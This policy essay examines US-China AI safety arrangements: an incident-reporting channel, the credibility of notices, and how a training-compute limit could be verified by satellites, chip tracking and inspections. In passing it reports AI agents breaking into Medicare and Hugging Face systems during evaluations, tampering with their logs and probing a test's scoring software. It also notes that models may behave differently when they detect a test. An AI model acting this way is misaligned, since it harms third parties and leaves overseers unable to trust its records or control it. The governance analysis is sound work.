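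An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other was behind it, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. OpenAI, by contrast, needed a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents. Governments can't use a hotline to share what nobody has worked out yet, so precautions agreed beforehand matter more in such a case. The American and Chinese experts in that report propose putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

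### Eighty-four days after Medicare

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of Medicare's statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

Depending on which day in August OpenAI learned of the intrusion, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened the second delay, but no channel between governments could have shortened the first, which depends on how closely a company watches its agents. Under a 72-hour rule, American officials would have heard by 3 September at the latest, and possibly by 4 August.

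If the portal had been Chinese, the first part of the delay would have been the more dangerous. Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion in June, traced it to American addresses and asked Washington. American officials could have checked with their own agencies, found nothing, and honestly replied that the United States was not involved. In September they would have had to admit that an American company was responsible. Beijing might reasonably have concluded that the first answer was a lie. Officials could have replied more carefully in June that they knew of no government operation but could not yet speak for every company.

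### What a false or late notice could gain

A government could use the channel to disguise an espionage operation as an accident. If Chinese investigators caught American spies in a ministry's network, Washington could report a runaway AI agent and ask for patience. Beijing might put off retaliation if it believed the report. It might also share its findings to help fix the supposed fault, and the Americans would learn which of their tools the Chinese had spotted. China could use the same trick against the United States.

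Delay can serve the sender too. It gives spies time to copy more files and remove traces, and gives a company time to consult its lawyers or wait until after a product launch. It also lets the sender see whether the victim notices. Suppose that admitting an undetected intrusion does a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being caught hiding it does 4. The government is better off keeping quiet if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%. A voluntary channel doesn't change this calculation much unless the two sides deal with each other often enough for a reputation for candour to matter.

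### What would make a notice believable

A notice is most persuasive when it reports an intrusion the victim hasn't found, because a spy who sends one gives up his access. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30% chance that an intrusion by American agents is accidental. They think Washington would report 60% of accidents before the victim noticed, but only 3% of espionage operations. An early notice would then raise their estimate to about 90%. Once the victim has complained, a spy has little to lose by claiming an accident. If the officials expect Washington to make that claim after 90% of accidents and 60% of espionage operations, hearing it would raise their estimate from 30% to only 39%.

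By this reasoning, a notice on 20 July about the July attack would have been rather unconvincing, since the victim had already announced it. A notice about the Medicare intrusion could have been more credible, even 84 days late, if the victim had not noticed the intrusion.

The victim can also check the times, addresses and list of opened files in a notice against its own records. The notice becomes more credible if it leads investigators to traces they had missed. But a spy could also give accurate details of his own break-in, so the details show only that the sender knows who did it. Evidence of an accident has to come from the test itself, such as the instructions the agents received and the other sites they tried to enter. Espionage would seem unlikely if an agent had attacked American and Chinese targets in the same hour while looking for the answer to a test question.

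Beijing would still have to trust the logs, and OpenAI's agents had tampered with some. A developer could copy every log to a separate machine that its agents can't reach, then publish the file's checksum at the end of each day. The checksum would reveal nothing about the contents. If the company later handed over a day's log, Chinese specialists could recalculate the checksum and confirm that nobody had changed the file since the checksum was published. Someone could still falsify a log from the start, but a spy agency would have to prepare its cover story before anyone discovered the operation.

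Outside investigators can help as well. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the software scoring their test worked. Chinese officials would have had to wait until then for this finding, and they might not trust an American organisation.

### Ships at sea and telephones nobody answered

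In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also gave them signals for announcing their manoeuvres. The two navies agreed to exchange information about collisions through their attachés and to review the agreement every year.

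Those rules governed behaviour before anything went wrong, while the AI channel so far covers only what governments tell each other afterwards. Attribution was also much easier for the navies. A Soviet captain could see the destroyer that had crossed his path and identify it as American by its flag. AI developers could make their test systems similarly identifiable by registering the systems' internet addresses, but an agent that took over another computer would no longer be using a registered address.

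The United States and China have had their own maritime arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998. Under it, officers who operate ships and aircraft meet to discuss safety. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They have since continued despite other disputes. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a meeting from 18 to 20 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

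Regular meetings have not ensured that crisis calls are answered. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, although the maritime agreement was already in force both times. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

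The Defense Telephone Link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If American officials had requested one when the July attack started, it would have gone through at about the time the attack ended.

China may leave a call unanswered to show displeasure, or because its leaders have not decided what to say. A written notice would avoid part of this problem, because it can arrive without anyone in Beijing agreeing to talk. The staff who receive it could start checking addresses and logs while their superiors decide how to respond. But the sender would not know whether anyone had read the notice, so an automatic receipt would help.

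### A standing dialogue

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building a standing body around the channel. It would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases and adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

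They take the maritime agreement as their main model and argue that US–China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The review function would be particularly useful after a case like the July attack. American and Chinese specialists could spend weeks comparing records, without pressure to decide on retaliation, and might agree on what happened.

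Kimmel warns that both governments may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing". Either could use a dialogue to have something to list in a summit statement, or to stall binding rules. A body with several subgroups could hold many meetings for either purpose. This objection would be much weaker if the first phase produced something outsiders could judge, such as a published definition of an incident.

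China might also demand concessions in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done in earlier arrangements. They think this is less likely if both governments feel similarly threatened, and they see signs of that. China's national emergency plan for 2025, for instance, put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The two IAPS proposals differ on military involvement. In one, Elmgren and Koh argue that civilian agencies should run the channel because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. The other, which Elmgren also helped write, proposes a standing dialogue that would include military subgroups. Military officials would be useful after an AI-enabled attack on a command network, but Beijing might suspend their subgroups, and the civilian ones too, in the next dispute over Taiwan. Keeping the notification line separate would reduce that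 danger.

Chinese experts do not oppose incident reporting in principle. Cai Cuihong objects to risk assessments defined by the United States alone but listed safety-incident reporting among the subjects for reciprocal exchange, according to AI Safety in China. The two sides would therefore need to write the definitions together. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

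### A promised action without a trigger

The channel passes the first test only in a general way. Both governments use the word "incidents", and Bessent has spoken of uncontrolled agents, but neither government's published sentence mentions an agent that breaks into foreign computers.

It fails the second test for now, because the records of both intrusions belong to OpenAI and the victims, and the two governments have no agreed method for examining such evidence together. The post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would be the most direct way to create one.

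The third test requires a threshold, but none has been published. The choice of threshold would matter, because an agent inside a Chinese health ministry's statistics system would meet Triolo's trigger but fall well short of Elmgren and Koh's.

On the fourth test, the two governments have promised to set up a channel but have not promised to use it to warn each other. If an American company discovered that its agent had been inside a Chinese hospital's network since the summer, the US government could choose not to tell China without breaking any published commitment.

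## What intelligence and inspection could confirm: a limit on training compute

The incident channel would be used only after an AI system had done something wrong, while a limit on training compute would apply earlier. Each government would promise that nobody under its control would train a model with more than an agreed number of operations. Neither government has publicly proposed this, but researchers have drafted several versions. Like the kilotons in the old limit on nuclear tests, operations are something both sides could in principle measure.

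Suppose the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. Each government would declare its large data centres and then try to check whether the other was complying. How much either could confirm would depend first on how much hardware a banned run needed.

### The hardware behind 10²⁶ operations

Researchers often count computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training. On paper an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate:

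10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 40 megawatts (MW) of power.

These assumptions agree fairly well with other figures. DeepSeek's account of training V3 implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on a similar chip, which would raise the number of chips to 35,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt of power per H100. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, 29,000 chips would need a site of 29 to 43 MW.

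Hardware needs rise and fall in proportion to the limit.

| Size of run (operations) | H100-class chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that specify a ban, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous.

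Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ run with a ninth of the compute, using about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. After four years it would need about 360 chips and half a megawatt. The true rate is uncertain, but with any steady improvement, a limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations permits more capable models every year. The two governments could lower the limit, but a forbidden run would then need less hardware and be easier to hide.

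### What each side could learn on its own

National technical means are the tools a state uses to observe another without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals interception. They are quite good at finding large data centres. Using only commercial satellite images, analysts can identify the main halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

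Satellite images can also expose exaggeration. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. A government that exaggerated its progress on a giant new computing site would have trouble fooling a rival that had satellites.

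Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, this method gave a wide range of 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 140,000 to 360,000 chips. Even the lower number is about five times what a 100-day run of 10²⁶ needs, so this rough estimate is good enough to identify a site that could break the limit.

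Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries seriously to hide them. Their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

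A 40 MW site is well above that line, but a developer willing to wait could instead use 10,000 chips for 289 days. If efficiency triples each year, 10,000 chips could reach the same capability in 100 days after about a year. Satellites alone would therefore support a limit at this level for only a short time.

Governments could also track the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. They expect that a fuller search would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small businesses with nothing to hide, but a million chips could carry out about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

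New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Nuclear suppliers are more numerous, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods under international export controls, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

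The two governments would have unequal access to evidence. The main chip suppliers are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington could get their sales records more easily than Beijing could. But Washington would struggle to count chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Beijing could learn a lot about American data centres from building permits, company announcements and local newspapers, which are less informative in China.

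Neither government could see what the chips were computing. With 200,000 H100-class chips, the operator of a site like Colossus could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks and then go back to serving customers. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much they use it. An image of the roof also does not show what a finished model can do or whether its safeguards work.

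Spies and intercepted messages might fill some of these gaps, but usually for only one government. If an American agent inside a Chinese company reported a secret training run, Washington might be convinced, but it could not prove the case to Beijing or anyone else without putting the agent at risk.

### Checks inside the data centre

Each side would need the other's help to learn how the chips are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three tasks: finding the chips, checking that nobody is using them for a large training run, and making sure that a model's test results are genuine.

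For the first task, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but each chip would hold a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Most existing chips would need to be replaced or given an extra processor.

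The second task is more difficult. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for compute, which might work as follows:

1. The operator records all the work its chips do and saves copies of each model as training proceeds.
2. An inspector picks a few stretches of this work and repeats them on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the results match the saved copies, the inspector can believe the operator's account of that work and of how many operations it took.
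4. The inspector adds up all the work and subtracts it from what the chips could have done. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, the site has complied.

The accounts of chip time would have to balance closely. A site with 200,000 chips has 73 million chip-days a year, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only 4% of them. If an operator couldn't account for 5% of its chips' time, it might have had an unusual number of repairs, or it might have trained a forbidden model. The accounting would also need computers that both governments trust, and Scher and Thiergart call building them "a tall order".

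Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They would need to enter the building and monitor the equipment, but would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

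The method suits a high limit much better than a low one, because a group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 226 days to perform 10²⁴. It would also become less reliable if developers learned to train models well over slow connections, which researchers are trying to do for commercial reasons.

A third approach puts a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

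### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group verification methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it checks | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own record of its work | Chips that both sides trust, perhaps replacing existing ones | Some features are common; serious security problems remain |
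| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Jointly vetted devices in the data centre | Needs research and testing |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the site's activity adds up to the declared work | Meters in the data centre and a separate trusted computing site | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | A safe way for staff to report | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
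| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Permission to question staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any sign of a violation | None from the other side | In use; others find it hard to check |

The three layers that governments could use soonest all depend on people, so they are not fully independent. A state that staffed a secret project with a few loyal engineers would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies at once. A Chinese engineer who told American officials about a secret training run would risk prosecution for espionage, and an American with a security clearance would face a similar risk. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a government would have to agree to them first.

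The other three layers are more objective, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals also apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They therefore suit a limit of 10²⁶, but don't cover a run of 10²⁴, which takes about 290 chips for 100 days.

### The draft treaty

The most demanding proposed compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty and commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council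 and try to bring in every other country.

The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, and officials would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because training keeps getting more efficient. They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating it would be illegal.

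Satellites would be little help in finding a forbidden training run that needs only 0.4 MW. The draft therefore relies on tracking the chips. Governments would move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the owner would probably have bought better chips by then. The 16-chip rule is therefore strict enough to prevent a banned run at a single unmonitored site. It would not stop someone from carrying out a smaller run without the required approval, because the same chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days.

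The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If efficiency rose threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations would after four years achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today, so a compute limit alone would not hold capability steady for long. Research is harder to inspect than chips, because a mathematician may improve a training method without using a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, directed at secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips and the wider spread of knowledge and equipment.

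Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would go without some useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. The United States would also give up its lead, which the Trump administration would be unlikely to accept at present. They write in the draft's commentary that the political will does not exist. The draft is useful here because it shows how intrusive inspection becomes when the limit is low.

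### Inspections that reveal too much

States have often refused inspections of this kind. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if caught. It will comply only if inspectors have more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. But inspections that are better at detecting cheating also expose more of the state's secrets. Suppose its rival can exploit those secrets for a gain of 20 multiplied by the chance of detection, and values the agreement at 5. The rival will then keep its side only if the chance of detection is 25% or less,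 which is too low to deter the first state from cheating, so no agreement can work. If a better inspection method halved what leaked, the rival would keep its side up to a 50% chance of detection, and any chance between a third and a half would be acceptable to both.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped it remove him. His obstruction convinced American officials that he still had weapons.

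The great powers had more success limiting warships between the world wars. Large ships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman regard domestic politics as secondary, but the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests suggests it can matter more than they allow. Seismic stations in the Soviet Union would have revealed little apart from the explosions, yet the White House rejected them. Their argument still applies well to AI. They expect the conflict to be worst when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary civilian work and takes place near other secrets. Training a model meets both conditions. The same building may contain a company's unreleased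 models, its customers' data and computing for an intelligence agency.

Following the example of the naval treaties, governments could limit what satellites can see, for example by banning data centres above 400 MW, instead of limiting training itself. Neither side would need inspectors. But the ban would also stop companies from building large sites to serve customers, and a developer could still use 10²⁶ operations to train a model at a permitted site. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check but deprived civilians of their vehicles.

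### Whether private checks would help

The other way round the problem is an inspection that reveals one fact and nothing else. American and Soviet negotiators did something like this in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

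A network tap that reported only "matches the declared work" or "does not match" would be the AI equivalent. Slow links between groups of chips would be another, and inspectors could check them without reading any code. In the example above, such devices would reduce how much information leaks at each level of detection, which could make an agreement possible where ordinary inspection would not.

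They would not remove every danger. Inspectors would still learn where the chips are, how many there are and how much power they use, which would help a saboteur, particularly if a treaty gathers all of a country's chips into a few places. Each side would also have to believe that the device was not a spying tool. After the dispute over an alleged backdoor in Claude, Chinese engineers would be very suspicious of an American-made processor in their data centres. Joint design would help, but Baker and colleagues treat untrusted suppliers as one of the harder problems with security features inside chips.

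Private checks also work only at sites the inspectors know about. If American intelligence suspected a hidden data centre inside a Chinese military base, a network tap in Shanghai would not help. Inspectors would have to enter the base, a kind of visit that both superpowers eventually refused to allow in the 1980s. The agreement could exempt military sites, but a government that wanted to cheat could then do so there.

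An international agency could carry out the inspections and report only whether each country had complied. Belfield proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could eventually inspect data centres. Under his proposal, only countries with approved regulations could import advanced chips. Beijing might like the agency, but his paper also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, and chip controls are already one of China's main complaints. As Coe and Vaynman note, both sides would have to trust the agency to be impartial and to keep spies out. The UN inspectors in Iraq also worked for an international body, and US intelligence used their inspections to spy.

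Private checks therefore answer part of Coe and Vaynman's objection. If engineers can get them to work, these checks could make it much safer to inspect declared commercial data centres. The objection remains strong for hidden and military sites.

### Obeying the limit and being safe

Baker and colleagues themselves note that even perfect verification would establish only that a training run used fewer operations than the limit. Governments would still need a separate analysis of whether the limit addressed the danger.

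A compute limit that covered only the first, largest stage of training could miss improvements in dangerous abilities. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 became better at cyberattack through post-training alone, so under such a limit it would have counted as no bigger than its predecessor. MIRI's draft separately limits post-training to 10²³ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but a well-chosen set of training examples can matter more than the amount of compute.

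Verifying risk directly would require verifying model tests. Scher and Thiergart explain how one country could let another test a secret model. The model would run inside sealed hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. The testers would see the model's answers but not its weights, and a check of the code and weights would confirm that it was the model the developer planned to release. Simple versions of this setup may be possible soon, though existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

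This would prove that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the model was safe, because testers might ask the wrong questions or the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as in its early stages. Verified answers would still be better than the present disputes, in which neither government accepts the other's account of what was tested.

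A compute limit also doesn't require the two governments to agree on why it is needed. Washington might want it to stop terrorists from getting hold of a dangerous model, while Beijing might want it to slow American laboratories. Scher and colleagues see such mixed motives as an advantage, since a government could support their treaty without sharing their fear of superintelligence. That would make a treaty easier to sign, but the two sides would have no common reason for the limit to guide them if they later had to decide whether to lower it.

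### Conditions for an agreement

A limit near 10²⁶ could support a common assessment if several conditions held, but the two governments do not yet have the evidence that each condition requires.

1. They would need to agree on how many chips each country has. The evidence would be sales records that match inspectors' counts, with a gap too small to hide a forbidden run. For a 100-day run, that means fewer than 29,000 missing chips, or about 3% of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

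2. A violation would have to need a site that the other side could expect to find. Each government could test this by asking its analysts to locate data centres of different sizes in a third country that had agreed to reveal the answers afterwards. If they reliably found sites of 5 MW, the limit could be lower than if they missed sites of 20.

3. Checks at declared sites would have to resist both cheating and spying. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the equipment. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small data centre that contains no secrets. One team would try to hide a training run from the devices, and the other would try to steal the model through them. Repeated failure by both teams would be good evidence that the devices work.

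4. The limit would need some connection to danger. Testers in both countries could examine open-weight models trained with different amounts of compute and see whether the larger ones were consistently better at, for example, building cyberattacks. They would have to repeat the work regularly, because each gain in efficiency changes the result. Without such evidence the two governments could still bargain over a number, as Nixon and Brezhnev did over 150 kilotons, but it would tell them little about risk.

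5. Both governments would have to know what happens when the figures don't add up. They might agree that an unexplained gap of more than 2% in a site's accounts leads to a visit within ten days, and that the operator stops all large training until the visit is over. A rehearsal would be the best evidence that they meant it. One government would report a made-up discrepancy, and the other would have to open a real data centre on time.
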